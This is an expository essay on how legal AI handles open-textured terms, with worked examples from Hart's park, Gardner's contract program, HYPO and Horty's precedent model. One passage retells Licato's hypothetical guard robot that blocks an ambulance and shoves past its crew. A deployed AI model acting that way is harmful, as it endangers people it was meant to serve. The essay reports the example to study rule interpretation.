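That conclusion comes from *negation as failure*, under which a program accepts "not Q" once every way of showing Q has failed. This is safe if the program contains everything that could make Q true, a condition called the *closed world assumption*. People reason this way when they see no train listed at 4.10 in a railway timetable and conclude that there isn't one. A statute that lists every route to citizenship supports similar reasoning, but a list of three kinds of vehicle does not, because it may be incomplete.

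Negation as failure makes every definition complete, so it leaves no room for open texture except in the undefined terms. It is also a convenient way to write exceptions:

> Violation(x) if Vehicle(x) and InPark(x) and not OnEmergencyCall(x).

The ambulance may enter if someone has recorded the emergency call. If nobody has, the program treats the call as not having happened and reports a violation. Missing information therefore helps the child, whose scooter nobody has shown to be a vehicle, and counts against the ambulance driver. Lawyers would see this as a burden of proof. It may be sensible, but the programmer imposed it by choosing where to put "not" in the rules.

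Sergot and colleagues found a case in which this produced the opposite of the Act's intended result. Under the Act, a newborn baby found abandoned in the UK counts as born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot show that the baby has a qualifying parent, so by negation as failure it concludes that the baby has none. It then treats the contrary as shown and does not grant citizenship. The group worked around this by making the program prompt the user for the negative fact, so that ignorance about the parents no longer counted as evidence against the baby.

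The parents may also turn up later and both fail to qualify. The drafters of the Act apparently hadn't foreseen this situation, since they made no provision for it. If it arose, the program would have to withdraw its conclusion that the baby was a citizen. Reasoning in which new information can overturn a conclusion is called *nonmonotonic*.

The Act leaves some judgements to a particular official. The Secretary of State may treat a twelve-month limit as six years if he "thinks fit". The group wrote one rule for the ordinary limit and another for the longer one, which also requires that the Secretary of State has decided to allow it. This encoding is faithful because the Act gives him the decision, whereas a clerk who types in whether a scooter is a vehicle may have no such power.

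### Leaving a gap in the middle

The computer scientist Uri Schild read the same kind of rules differently. In the approach that Bench-Capon and Visser attribute to him, failing every condition for "vehicle" shows only that the facts have not established that the word applies. The rules may be identical to those in a complete definition, and only the interpretation of failure changes. Schild later added separate conditions under which a term does not apply. For the park, a programmer might write:

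> Vehicle(x) if HasMotor(x) and CarriesAdults(x) and NeedsNumberPlate(x).
>
> NotVehicle(x) if PushedByHand(x) and CarriesBaby(x).

The program classifies the ambulance as a vehicle and a pram as not a vehicle. The scooter meets neither set of conditions, so the program returns no answer for it. A definition that leaves some cases undecided in this way is a *partial definition*, the form that suits Hart's distinction between core and penumbra.

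Whether an unforeseen object falls into the gap depends on how the conditions are written. If the programmer, thinking of buses, had required only a motor and a passenger, the program would classify a powered wheelchair as a vehicle without flagging the case as doubtful.

The ambulance still needs an exception, which the programmer could also define partially. An ambulance on its way to an injured child is on an emergency call, and one whose crew has stopped for lunch is not. If the crew comes back for a stretcher they left behind, the program could let a warden decide whether that counts as an emergency call.

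### Arguing both sides

A warden who receives no answer about the scooter doesn't learn why it is doubtful. The programmer could provide the reasons by letting the two sets of conditions overlap:

> Vehicle(x) if HasMotor(x) and CarriesPerson(x).
>
> NotVehicle(x) if MadeForChildren(x) and WalkingPace(x).

The scooter now meets both. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so the program cannot treat both results as proofs, though it can treat them as arguments.

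In the 1980s, Trevor Bench-Capon and Marek Sergot proposed that a program should derive every argument for and against applying an open-textured term, as two lawyers would, and that an adjudicator should choose between them. At first they left that choice to the user. Bench-Capon's *Open Texture and Argumentation* looks back on the proposal and illustrates the problem with a welfare payment for pensioners whose homes are "hard to heat". A program in the style of the nationality encoding asks the user whether 23 Acacia Avenue is hard to heat, which is the question the user needed help with. Replacing the phrase with a figure for heating bills would give a definite answer, but a court might not accept it. Bench-Capon and Sergot also rejected probabilities and degrees of truth, because nobody could sensibly determine the numbers.

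Others extended the idea from single terms to whole provisions. *Legal interpretation in expert systems* recommends storing several meanings for each provision, rather than only the one that looks most plausible when the programmers build the system. Even then, the program has only the readings someone thought of. *Formalizing multiple interpretation of legal knowledge* therefore argues that it would be unsound to automate the reasoning fully, and that the user must be able to contribute. For example, a warden might know that batteries like the scooter's have caught fire, and this could be a reason to keep the scooter out that no programmer had considered.

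### Choosing between the arguments

One way to choose is to rank the rules. Each rule is defeasible, and a *superiority relation* records which rule beats which. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes a logic of this kind, in which a conclusion has to survive every rule for the opposite conclusion. For the ambulance, the programmer writes:

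1. A vehicle in the park normally breaks the rule.
2. An ambulance on an emergency call normally does not.
3. Rule 2 is superior to rule 1.

Both rules apply, but rule 2 overrides rule 1, so there is no violation. If the call is over, only rule 1 applies, and the ambulance has to leave. The programmer can add another exception later without rewriting rule 1.

Sometimes a general principle can supply the ranking. In work that Bench-Capon describes, Henry Prakken used three principles to resolve conflicts between laws, preferring the more specific law, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. Specificity is enough for the ambulance, because ambulances on emergency calls are a special case of vehicles. It isn't enough for the scooter, because neither condition is a special case of the other. A family car has a motor and carries people but isn't a slow toy, and a wooden tricycle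 is a slow toy without a motor. The other two principles don't help either, because both conditions are interpretations of the same bylaw. Bench-Capon and Visser note that Prakken was dealing with exceptions and conflicting norms, not with open texture.

The principles can also conflict. Suppose a national law lets ambulances go anywhere, and a later bylaw keeps all traffic, ambulances included, off one lawn. The bylaw is more recent and more specific, but the national law has more authority. Prakken at first always preferred the more specific argument, but later accepted that people could argue about which principle should take priority. In *The use of meta-rules in rule based legal computer systems*, Schild and Herzog (1993) similarly added rules about rules to a program based on legislation, partly to deal with the vagueness of legal rules.

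Jaap Hage and his colleagues treated the conditions as reasons to be weighed. In their logic, a relation called "outweighs" holds between reasons, and several weak reasons can together defeat one that is stronger than any of them. Suppose the scooter's motor outweighs its low speed and also outweighs the fact that it is a toy. The low speed and the fact that it is a toy might still outweigh the motor together. The two separate comparisons don't determine whether they do, so someone has to specify it. With three reasons on each side, there are seven possible combinations per side and therefore 49 comparisons.

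Giving each reason a number would shorten the list. If the motor counts for 3 and the other two reasons for 2 each, the scooter is not a vehicle, by 4 to 3. But people may call the scooter a toy partly because it is slow, and adding the numbers would then count its slowness twice. Hage's own relation has no numbers, and people can give reasons for and against the claim that one reason outweighs another. Weighing is also more flexible than a ranked list of exceptions. If a passer-by drives into the park to take the injured child to hospital, a rule about ambulances doesn't cover the car, but the reason for that rule still applies.

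Bench-Capon explains how programs came to include the purposes behind such choices. Each argument promotes a *value*, and an *audience* is a ranking of the values. Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if A attacks B and the audience does not prefer B's value to A's. For example, the argument for banning the scooter might promote safety, the argument for admitting it might promote children's play, and each attacks the other. Only the argument for the ban succeeds for a council that ranks safety above play, and only the argument for admitting the scooter succeeds for a council with the opposite ranking. The model fits the fact that judges on the same court can find opposite arguments persuasive. It represents what Hart called indeterminacy of aim as a missing ranking of the values.

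### Degrees and a third truth value

Some logics represent doubt in the truth values. In fuzzy logic, Vehicle(scooter) might be true to degree 0.4. A common method gives "A and B" the lower of its two degrees, so a scooter that is definitely in the park violates the ban on vehicles to degree 0.4. A three-valued logic adds "undetermined" to true and false. Whether a scooter in the park violates the ban is then undetermined, but once it leaves, "it is a vehicle and it is in the park" is false whether or not a scooter is a vehicle. This avoids an arbitrary number but treats all doubtful objects alike. Both methods suit vagueness, where the doubtful cases lie on a known scale, better than cases nobody foresaw. Giving a surrogate and an egg donor 0.5 each would only classify each as a mother to degree 0.5. A program written before surrogacy would not return "undetermined" either, if its only condition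 for being a mother was giving birth. *Combining Fuzzy Logic and Formal Argumentation*, by Tettamanzi, Liao and colleagues, uses degrees alongside arguments about how to interpret a norm, and tests the combination on an example from medically assisted reproduction.

### A robot at the park gate

In all these designs, a person supplies a ranking, a weight or a verdict. Licato (2021), in *How Should AI Interpret Rules?*, wants the machine to work out which reading is best. In the essay's example, a homeowners' association buys a guard robot and gives it the rule "No vehicles in the park." The robot takes a child's toy car and throws it out. The association limits the rule to motorised vehicles, and the robot then counts a motorised wheelchair as a violation. A neural network trained on examples of park enforcement does better for a while, until the robot blocks an ambulance and pushes back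 when the crew push past. It also turns away half of a group on mini-mopeds and ignores the rest, because its confidence that a moped is a vehicle is 50.01% for some and 49.99% for the others.

The association finally bans motorised devices louder than 75 decibels, with "reasonable exceptions" for ethical or emergency reasons. A charity then arrives for its annual picnic on scooters that make 75.1 decibels. Licato lists arguments that a good interpreter would consider. The arguments for an exception are that charity is an ethical reason in the ordinary sense, and that nobody stops a driver for doing 75.1 miles an hour where the limit is 75. The arguments against are that the rule was made to limit noise, that the scooters exceed the limit, and that an exception would make it harder to treat later visitors consistently. Legal scholars sort such *interpretive arguments* into types, such as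 arguments from ordinary meaning, precedent or purpose.

Licato proposes that the robot act on the reading with the best support from *minimally defeasible* arguments, which leave an opponent the fewest and weakest attacks. For example, if a traveller sees one white sheep in Scotland, the conclusion that at least one sheep in Scotland is white is much harder to attack than the conclusion that all sheep are white. To find such arguments, Licato suggests something like a trial, in which each side makes its strongest case and revises it in response to the other. Minimal defeasibility is meant to tell programmers what to search for. Licato concedes that it does not define the strength of an argument, since we need to know already which attacks are strong.

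The essay compares this robot with an "oracle" that reaches equally good verdicts but gives no arguments. If the oracle admits one charity and refuses another, the second can't tell whether it was treated fairly. If the robot explains that it admitted the first because its picnic was a rare event, the association can check whether that reason also applies to the second. This seems a good reason to want arguments. Licato also doubts that an oracle could find the best readings without weighing arguments internally. This is less convincing, because people often recognise a good answer before they can defend it.

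Licato makes two objections to having the robot stop whenever it is unsure. The first is that inaction is also a decision. For example, a robot that stops in the gateway keeps the ambulance out. The second is that a robot with no skill in interpretation may not notice that it should be unsure.

The scooter is a harder case for Licato's proposal. When two arguments are about equally strong because they rest on different values, Licato would let the robot choose the reading that its main stakeholders, who might be its owners, the public or the legal authorities, would find more acceptable. The scooter sets safety against play, so this tiebreaker might decide the whole case. A robot that treats its owners as the main stakeholders could then favour residents over a child visiting from the next street.

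Licato also suggests that some readings become correct only when the proper authority has considered the arguments for them. Similarly, saying "I now pronounce you man and wife" marries a couple only if the speaker has the authority to marry them. If the same is true of "vehicle", the robot can't settle the word's meaning, however good its arguments, unless the association grants it that power or adopts its reading afterwards.

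### Language models as opposing counsel

In 2021 Licato thought that AI could not yet produce such lists of arguments consistently. Newer systems use language models for this task. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which models first translate statutes into logical constraints. A prosecution model and a defence model then separately extract facts and relevant statutes from a case. A *solver*, a program that checks whether constraints can all be true together, tests each side's argument against the encoded statutes. A judge model combines the results with statutory interpretation and similar precedents to reach a verdict. The system consistently outperformed the alternatives on public legal benchmarks.

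*Which Changes Matter?* (2026) uses a similar design, called LexGuard. Its prosecutor model looks for facts that support liability, and its defence model looks for missing elements, exceptions and alternative interpretations. Each fact must point to a passage in the case description, which makes it harder for a model to invent one. The two models also debate statutes that are easy to confuse, and the solver determines which of the proposed rules apply.

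This arrangement should work well for the ambulance, because the defence finds the emergency call in the description and the solver applies the exception. For the scooter, the judge model has to choose unless the encoded bylaw already contains a condition that settles the case. Good benchmark results are weak evidence about how well it chooses, because benchmarks usually score verdicts against recorded answers, and the bylaw does not determine an answer for the scooter.

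The judge model might also favour whichever side argues better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by giving a model a legal issue and arguments that an advocate model wrote for each party. A formal check like the one Heydari and Leowald propose offers some protection. In the park example, it could reject a ruling on the scooter that never mentioned children's play, but it could not determine how heavily the council should weigh that play against safety.

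## Programs that separate hard cases from easy ones

A program that cannot weigh a child's play against safety could decide only the easy cases and leave the scooter to a person, but somebody first has to tell it which cases are easy. Susskind left that to trained users, while Anne Gardner wanted the program to do it. *The Design of a Legal Analysis Program* (Gardner, 1983) describes a system that separates the questions it has enough information to resolve from those that "competent lawyers could argue either way". The project became a Stanford dissertation, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, and, in 1987, a book. According to the dissertation's abstract, legal writers had taken the distinction between hard and clear cases for granted more often than they had explored it.

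### Offers, acceptances and four legal states

Gardner chose the part of contract law that determines whether two people have made a contract. Typically, one makes an offer and the other accepts it. Law students practise on exam questions in which a short story contains several disputable points, and they are marked partly on how many they notice.

The program could not read such a story, so Gardner translated each one into logic by hand. A seller's telegram accepting an offer for a carload of salt became a page of formulas recording, among other things, that the exchange included a transfer of salt, that the quantity was one carload, and that the seller presupposed an earlier offer. Greenspun, in *Computer-Aided Law?*, calls this an "agonizing hand process". The translation also settles some of the classification before the program starts, because whoever writes the formulas has to decide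 what each sentence was doing.

The program then worked at three levels. The top level was a network of legal states, connected by events such as offers, acceptances and rejections. Edwina Rissland, a computer scientist who reviewed the book in 1988, says the network had 23 states. Greenspun cites a page of the book for four states and ten "interesting" connections between them. Four is probably right, since it fits the results the program could report: no legal relations, an offer pending, a contract, or a contract with a proposal to change it.

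The next level consisted of about 20 legal rules. The program could move from "no legal relations" to "offer pending" only if the facts satisfied nine conditions, including that the terms were reasonably certain and that the person making the offer seemed ready to be bound by it. When two rules competed and gave different results, the program treated the question as hard.

The lowest level was for terms that no legal rule defined, such as "reasonably certain". For these, Gardner supplied common-sense rules and about 100 generalized fact patterns. A fact pattern describes a typical situation that a term covers or excludes, not a particular lawsuit. Gardner planned a fourth level to try to answer the hard questions, but had not built it when the book appeared.

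### How the program decides that a question is hard

When the legal rules run out, the program has to find out whether an undefined term applies. In Rissland's account, it proceeds like this:

1. It tries to derive a tentative "yes" or "no" from the commonsense rules.
2. If it gets an answer, it looks for matching fact patterns that support the opposite one. If there are none, the question is easy and the tentative answer stands.
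3. If some matching patterns support the tentative answer and others oppose it, the question is hard.
4. If all the matching patterns oppose the tentative answer, they override it. The question is easy, with the opposite answer.
5. If the commonsense rules give no answer, the patterns decide alone. The question is easy if they all agree, and hard if they point both ways or if nothing matches.

Gordon (1989), in *Issue Spotting in a System for Searching Interpretation Spaces*, describes step 4 differently from Rissland. In Gordon's version, any conflict between a rule and a matching pattern makes the question hard. Suppose a commonsense rule treats anyone who writes "I accept" as accepting, while a fact pattern classifies a reply with a new price as not an acceptance. A customer answers, "I accept, but at half the price." The question is hard in Gordon's version, but Rissland's gives an easy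 "no", which is what nearly every contract lawyer would say.

Step 2 is a sensible way to handle Hart's core. Cases as plain as a bus in the park seldom reach a court, so a program that required a precedent for every case would classify them as doubtful. Gardner's program could accept the commonsense answer because no precedent in its collection contradicted it.

When the program reached a hard question, it split the analysis, assumed one answer in one branch and the opposite answer in the other, and continued with both. This produced a tree of possible analyses, with a hard question at each branching point.

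### The carload of salt

Gardner's main example is an exam question about a buyer and a seller of salt. On 1 July the buyer sends a telegram that mentions customers waiting and an immediate need, and asks, "Will you supply carload at $2.40 per cwt?" (hundredweight). On 12 July the seller wires back to accept the buyer's "offer", with cash on delivery. The next day the buyer posts a purchase order accepting the seller's "offer", with small print on the back that gives the buyer 30 days to pay. Later that day someone else offers salt at $2.30, and the buyer sends the seller a telegram saying to ignore the purchase order and that the offer of 12 July is rejected. The seller receives this telegram the same day and the purchase order on 14 July.

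Each side calls the other's message an offer, and the story supports more than one reading. If the first telegram was an offer still open eleven days later, the seller may have created a contract by accepting it. If it was only an enquiry, the seller's reply was probably the first offer, and the buyer may have accepted it with the purchase order. Under a common rule, a posted acceptance takes effect when the sender posts it, so the buyer's second telegram would have come too late. But the small print asks for credit where the seller wanted cash, so the purchase order may not have been an acceptance.

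For the first telegram alone, the program built a decision tree with eight endpoints. One led to "offer pending" and the other seven left the parties with no legal relations. Some of the seven were absurd, such as the one reached by trying to treat the remark about having customers as the offer. In one of the two that deserved attention, the terms were not reasonably certain. In the other, they were, but the buyer did not seem ready to be bound. Since both led to the same legal state, the program merged them and kept two analyses, one with an offer and one without.

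The program then took each analysis through the later messages and ended with nine analyses. Greenspun thinks this pruning was essential, because a person has to read the final tree. If a story raised ten independent yes-or-no questions and the program kept every combination, the reader would have to go through 2¹⁰, or 1,024, analyses.

The book follows the program through other problems of the same type. Evens, in a 1989 review also titled *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning*, found these examples illuminating. Susskind, in *Critical note*, had read them but wondered whether the method would work in larger branches of law. The examples show how the program reaches its verdicts. Measuring how often the verdicts are right would require comparing them with lawyers' opinions on questions Gardner had not used to build the program.

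### Why a bigger collection makes everything look hard

Rissland's main objection was that the method depends on a small, tidy set of examples. Lawyers have argued both sides of most questions that reach a court, and judges have sometimes accepted the weaker side. A realistic collection will therefore nearly always contain a case that contradicts the program's tentative answer, so the program will classify nearly every question as hard.

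If courts depart from the usual answer to a question once in fifty cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that a collection of n cases on that question contains at least one opposed case is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. This is about 18% for 10 cases, 87% for 100, and 98% for 200. The chance rises because the program has more cases stored, even though the law is no less settled.

The suggested repair is to discard opposed cases that are weak, for example because a court has since overruled them or because their facts differ from the new ones in some important way. HYPO, a program that compares precedents feature by feature, offers one way to judge this. The repair is surely needed, but it brings back some of the original difficulty, because the two lawyers are often arguing about whether an opposed case is weak. The buyer's lawyer will say that an old decision about a telegram governs the salt dispute,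 and the seller's lawyer will say that it concerned a different kind of telegram. A program that discards the decision and then reports the question as easy treats this dispute as already settled in the seller's favor.

### Issues without easy and hard

Gordon avoided the problem by dropping the distinction from the search. His system looks for arguments for and against a conclusion and records the smallest set of assumptions that each argument needs. An assumption in one of these sets is an *issue* if the parties have not already granted it.

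Gordon's example uses Hart's park. The user enters as facts that bicycles are vehicles and that a certain object is a bicycle, and adds a general rule that vehicles may not enter. The system can then construct an argument for keeping the bicycle out. If the user adds a general rule that bicycles may enter, the system can also construct an argument for letting it in. Whether each rule applies to this bicycle is now an issue. The
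 claim that bicycles are vehicles is not an issue because the user entered it as a fact, but it would become one if the user entered it as an assumption.

This design has an advantage over Gardner's program, which may report hard questions that don't affect the outcome. Suppose a seller plainly withdrew a proposal before anyone replied to it. Lawyers could still argue about whether its terms were certain enough for an offer, but there would be no contract either way. Because Gordon's system keeps only the assumptions an argument needs, it leaves such questions out, at least for the arguments it has found so far.

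But the list includes easy issues as well as hard ones. To shorten it, a lawyer grants whatever seems beyond dispute, and the system works out which issues remain. This is a reasonable way to prepare a case, but it leaves the sorting to a person, as Susskind's approach did. It would not much help a council that wanted its website to answer simple questions about the park and pass the others on.

### Seven degrees of hardness

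More recent work treats hardness as a matter of degree. Zheng, Grossi and Verheij (2021), in *Hardness of Case-Based Decisions*, start with a set of past cases and a ranking of them, in which a landmark decision might stand above an ordinary one. A new situation raises a question, and there is one argument for answering "yes" and another for answering "no". Each argument gets the strongest label it qualifies for:

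- *Conclusive* (3): at least one past case has the same facts, and all the cases that do gave this answer.
- *Presumptive* (2): a case with the same facts gave this answer, and no case with those facts ranks above it.
- *Coherent* (1): some case with the same facts gave this answer.
- *Incoherent* (0): no case with the same facts gave it.

The numbers are used only to count steps between labels. A question is easier when its two labels are further apart, because one argument is then much stronger than the other. If two questions have the same gap, the one with stronger arguments is easier. Only seven pairs of labels are possible, so there are seven degrees of hardness.

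Zheng and colleagues illustrate them with past decisions that relied on witnesses, where a decision based on an expert witness outranks one based on a non-expert. The table lists the easiest question first. "Silent" means the decision had the same facts but did not answer the question.

| Labels of the two arguments | Gap | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive, incoherent | 3 | Expert: yes |
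| Presumptive, incoherent | 2 | Expert: yes; non-expert: silent |
| Presumptive, coherent | 1 | Expert: yes; non-expert: no |
| Coherent, incoherent | 1 | Expert: silent; non-expert: yes |
| Presumptive, presumptive | 0 | Expert: yes; expert: no |
| Coherent, coherent | 0 | Expert: silent; non-expert: yes; non-expert: no |
| Incoherent, incoherent | 0 | Expert: silent |

The ranking partly answers Rissland's objection. If a low-ranking decision opposes a high-ranking one, the question moves from the first row to the third and stays fairly easy. But this works only if somebody has ranked the decisions. When they all rank equally, every coherent argument is also presumptive, so one opposing decision among a thousand puts the question in the fifth row, just as an even split would.

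In the last row, where no past decision answers the question, the theory rates the question as hard as possible. That rating is right for a strange new machine, but a bus is an easy case even if nobody has ever litigated it. Gardner's commonsense rules cover the bus, and a theory based only on past decisions has no equivalent.

Zheng and colleagues also apply their theory to a real legal question whose answer changed over time. When New Yorkers have a car accident in Ontario, a New York court has to choose between New York and Ontario law. For decades, New York courts used the law of the place where the accident happened. In 1954, they began to use a "center-of-gravity" rule for contract disputes, applying the law of the place with the closest connection to the dispute. They made an exception to the old rule in a 1961 accident case and extended the center-of-gravity rule to accidents in *Babcock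 v. Jackson* (1963).

By 1961, just before *Babcock*, whether the old rule applied in full to accident cases had become a hard question under the theory, in the fifth row of the table. But whether the center-of-gravity rule applied to them was still in the first row, with a conclusive argument for "no", because no accident case had ever used it. Two years later the court answered "yes". A lawyer in 1961 could have predicted this from the contract cases, but under the theory only earlier accident cases count when the question is about accident cases.

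### Which mistake costs more

A program that sorts cases can label an easy case as hard, which wastes a reviewer's time, or label a hard case as easy, which gives somebody an answer the law does not support. Setting the program to label more cases as hard reduces the second kind of error but increases the first.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are hard. A cautious program refers 300 to a lawyer and catches 95 of the hard ones, so it refers 205 easy questions needlessly and misses 5 hard ones. A bolder program refers 120 and catches 80, with 40 needless referrals and 20 misses. If a needless referral costs $50 and a miss costs m dollars, the cautious program's errors cost 10,250 + 5m dollars and the bolder one's cost 2,000 + 20m. The cautious program is cheaper once a miss costs more than $550. For a parking fine, the bolder program may well be the better choice. A wrong answer about somebody's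 nationality could easily cost more than $550, so the council or ministry should accept the extra referrals in such cases.

Sending a lawyer an easy question is also the easier mistake to notice, because the lawyer can see at once that the question is easy. When the program answers a hard question as though it were easy, no lawyer looks at it. The program's owners could catch some of these mistakes, and estimate how often they happen, by having lawyers review a random sample of the "easy" answers, though this would cost more.

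In a later paper, Gordon gives an example in which a warning is more useful than an answer. American courts might disagree about whether a houseboat is a "home" that the police need a warrant to search. A program that followed only one line of decisions could give an officer the answer that no warrant is needed. If it reported the disagreement instead, the officer could get a warrant and avoid the risk of losing the evidence.

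But calling every case hard causes problems beyond lawyers' fees. People need to predict how the law will treat them, and Gordon adds that clear cases limit the power of judges, who should have to give an especially good justification for departing from a clear result. If a program described every application as arguable, an official could more easily favour a friend.

### Is "hard case" open-textured too?

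Endicott pointed out that "clear case" is itself vague, and Gardner's description of a hard question has the same problem. If nineteen of twenty contract lawyers say the buyer's first telegram was only an enquiry, it is uncertain whether the question counts as hard. Susskind asks where someone sorting such cases should start. Legal practice suggests treating a case as clear until someone finds a problem, while legal theory suggests the opposite.

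A designer could set a threshold, such as two dissenters in twenty, but must also decide who counts as competent and whether a dissenter has offered a real argument. Gordon assumes that each interpretation has some reasonable basis in a legal source, but leaves open how to tell plausible interpretations from ludicrous ones.

Sorting may still be feasible, because deciding whether a question is disputable can be much easier than answering it. Law students learn to recognize disputable questions long before anyone would trust them to resolve one. If a program cannot confidently classify a case as easy, it can treat the case as hard, which adds only a referral to a lawyer or, in newer systems, to a language model. This safeguard works only when the program detects the uncertainty. In the case of the memorial truck, unless someone has stored an example about memorials, Gardner's method would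 find no opposed pattern and report an easy violation.

Gordon's later paper gives "hard" an exact definition. Roughly, a case is clear if the known interpretations of the law support one result and none of them supports the other, and hard if they support both results or neither. For any fixed list of interpretations, a case is either clear or hard, although working out which may take an impractical amount of computation, and in some logics no procedure is sure to finish. But the list can't include interpretations that lawyers have not thought of yet. A higher court may find an unwritten exception and reverse a result that every known interpretation supported. Susskind uses the term "retrospectively hard" for such a case, which was clear before the decision and is clear after it, but with the opposite answer.

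Gardner later saw how this happens in a real lawsuit, when she worked with the official whom the U.S. Supreme Court had appointed to examine *United States v. Alaska*, a dispute over who owned the seabed, and possibly the oil, off Alaska's north coast. Her *Rules and Cases for Legal Reasoning* reports that existing computer models could account for only a "disappointingly small" part of the reasoning. One difficulty was an international treaty's definition of a bay, which sets out some general conditions and then a geometrical test. Alaska argued that any water that passes the test automatically meets the conditions. The disagreement was about how the definition's sentences fit together, so storing one logical version of it in a program would have meant choosing a side in advance.

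Another question was about a pier that ran a mile out to sea. A statute gave the state the seabed within three miles of its coastline, and the treaty indicated that the coastline included the end of the pier. A program that held the statute, the treaty and the decisions connecting them would have measured from the end of the pier and had no reason to classify the question as hard. The federal government then argued for an exception based on the statute that authorised the Trans-Alaska pipeline, the rules for building in navigable waters, and judge-made law about officials who ignore their own regulations. The official's report cited more than forty statutes, and Gardner writes that nobody could have known in advance which of them a program would need.

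## Letting precedents fix what a term covers

Nobody could have listed in advance every source that bore on Alaska's pier, but once a court has decided such a question, later courts can start from its answer. Each decision settles a little more of what a term covers, so the term can become more definite without anyone defining it. Hart's judge had to ask whether a toy car was "sufficiently" like a motor car in "relevant" respects, and a program that reasons from past decisions needs exact criteria for both words.

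### Thirteen ways to compare trade secrets

In *Modelling Legal Argument* (1986), the computer scientist Kevin Ashley proposed a program called HYPO, and a 1990 book describes the finished version. HYPO dealt with trade secret cases, in which a company typically sues a rival or a former employee for misusing confidential information. Ashley pointed out that lawyers can argue from cases even when a rule's predicates are too poorly defined to show whether the rule applies. HYPO used actual decisions to argue about hard questions, whereas Gardner's program had used generalised examples to detect them.

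Some similarities between cases are no reason to decide them the same way. In Ashley's example, a defendant's lawyer cites an earlier case that the plaintiff lost, but the two cases are alike only in that both plaintiffs are corporations. If that were enough, no corporate plaintiff could ever win. The plaintiff's lawyer can reply by citing a case that a corporate plaintiff won, or by pointing to another fact that explains why the earlier plaintiff lost.

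HYPO avoided such arguments by comparing cases only along certain *dimensions*, respects in which a case can be stronger or weaker for one side. Greenspun recounts that Ashley chose 13 dimensions by hand and placed 30 precedents on them. One is whether an employee brought documents or devices from the old job, which helps the company that is suing. Another is the number of people who knew the secret, which Bench-Capon and Visser use to show that dimensions have a direction. If a company won despite having told 50 outsiders, a company that told only 10 is in a stronger position on this dimension, even though 10 is not close to 50.

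Given a new dispute, HYPO works like this:

1. It finds the dimensions that apply to the facts.
2. It orders the 30 precedents by the dimensions they share with the dispute. The order is partial, so it can leave two precedents unranked.
3. It selects the closest precedents that each side can cite. A side can cite a case if that side won it and the case shares at least one dimension in its favour.
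4. It writes an argument for each side in three steps, with a citation, a response and a rebuttal.
5. It changes the facts and shows how the arguments would change.

Suppose an engineer takes design notes to a new employer, and the old employer had shown the design to ten customers. The old employer sues and cites a case in which another engineer took notes and the company won. The defence responds that the company in that case had told nobody about its design, and cites a second case in which an engineer took notes but the company lost. The old employer answers that the company in the second case had told five thousand people, which made its claim much weaker than this one.

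The last step imitates judges, who often test an argument with invented facts. Ashley quotes the Supreme Court hearing in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios*, where the film studios' lawyer argued that Sony was responsible for illegal copying if it sold video recorders knowing that buyers would copy protected programmes. A justice asked whether Xerox was then responsible for illegal photocopies. "To be consistent, Your Honor, I'd have to say yes," the lawyer replied, and the justice called that a rather extreme position.

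Ashley tested HYPO on real disputes and found that its citations and arguments overlapped a good deal with those of the lawyers and judges involved. That is good evidence that the dimensions captured what lawyers consider relevant. But HYPO does not decide which side should win, and two precedents that were decided for opposite sides may both closely resemble the new dispute.

### What a decision commits later judges to

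Horty (2011), in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent*, asked how a decision can constrain later courts in different cases and still leave them some freedom. He developed a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond into the answer that each decision ranks some reasons above others, and that later courts must respect this ranking.

The account uses factors, which are simpler than HYPO's dimensions. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), a test of legal reasoning in language models, defines a *factor* as a legally relevant fact that favours one of the parties. A factor is either present or absent. In the version that *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out, a precedent consists of the factors in the case, the outcome, and a *reason*, meaning the factors favouring that outcome that the judge considered sufficient.

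Let R be the reason and C the set of all the factors in the case that favoured the losing side. By deciding as they did, the judge ranked R above C. Adding more support to a reason can't make it weaker, and removing factors from C can't make C stronger. So the decision also ranks other sets of factors:

> V > W whenever R ⊆ V and W ⊆ C.

Here V is any set of factors for the winning side, W is any set for the losing side, and R ⊆ V means everything in R is also in V. A collection of decisions is inconsistent if it ranks some V above some W and also ranks W above V. A later judge who starts with a consistent collection must keep it consistent. If only one outcome does that, the judge must reach that outcome. Otherwise, the judge is free to choose.

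### A motorcycle, a wheelchair and a mobility scooter

Suppose that the wardens of Hart's park must follow each other's rulings, and that they have made only two. One warden kept out a motorcycle, ruling that it is a vehicle because it has a motor and is fast. Another let in a powered wheelchair, ruling that it is not a vehicle because it is a mobility aid. The table shows what these rulings settle about some other machines.

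| Object | Factors for "vehicle" | Factors against | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | motor, fast, noisy | narrow | Vehicle (decided) |
| Powered wheelchair | motor | narrow, mobility aid | Not a vehicle (decided) |
| Slow mobility scooter | motor | narrow, mobility aid | Not a vehicle (forced) |
| Quiet electric motorcycle | motor, fast | narrow | Vehicle (forced) |
| Fast mobility scooter | motor, fast | narrow, mobility aid | Free |
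| Child's electric scooter | motor | narrow, toy | Free |

The slow mobility scooter has the same factors as the wheelchair. A warden who kept it out would rank "motor" above "narrow" and "mobility aid" together, reversing the ranking in the wheelchair ruling. So the scooter gets in, even if the warden on duty would have decided the wheelchair case differently.

If the mobility scooter is fast, the warden can admit or exclude it without contradicting either ruling. The motorcycle ruling put "motor" and "fast" above "narrow", but the motorcycle wasn't a mobility aid. The wheelchair ruling put "mobility aid" above "motor", but the wheelchair wasn't fast.

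A quick check for any row is whether the new case contains the precedent's reason and no opposing factors beyond those in the precedent. If so, the precedent forces its outcome on the new case. Prakken (2021), in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts of precedential constraint*, identifies simple tests of this kind, based on the relevant differences between the two cases.

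A judge's stated reason can matter as much as the outcome. The electric motorcycle is a vehicle because the first warden relied only on the motor and the speed. If that warden had also relied on the noise, a later warden would be free to decide either way about the electric motorcycle, which is quiet. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* calls Horty's main account the *reason model*. In the more cautious *result model*, the reason always includes every factor that favoured the winner.

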